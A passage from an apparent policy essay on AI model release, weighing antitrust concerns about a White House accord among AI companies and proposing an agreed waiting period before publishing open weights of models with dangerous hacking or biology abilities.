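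Competition law is another difficulty. Gan notes that the companies in the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. American authorities weigh the benefits of some joint standards against the harm to competition, and a safety standard is easier to defend than an agreement on prices or output. A joint promise not to publish dangerous weights resembles both, because it would also protect the members from companies that host their models at lower prices.

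An agreed waiting period might be easier to accept than a permanent ban. Developers could promise not to publish a model with a listed dangerous ability until, say, nine months after the first closed model showed it. In the worked example, A and B would both wait until month 9, and the lag would grow from five months to nine. C would not have to change its plans. Everyone could check the date, and the companies would give up less revenue than under a ban. A waiting period would work better for hacking than for biology, where defences take much longer to build.
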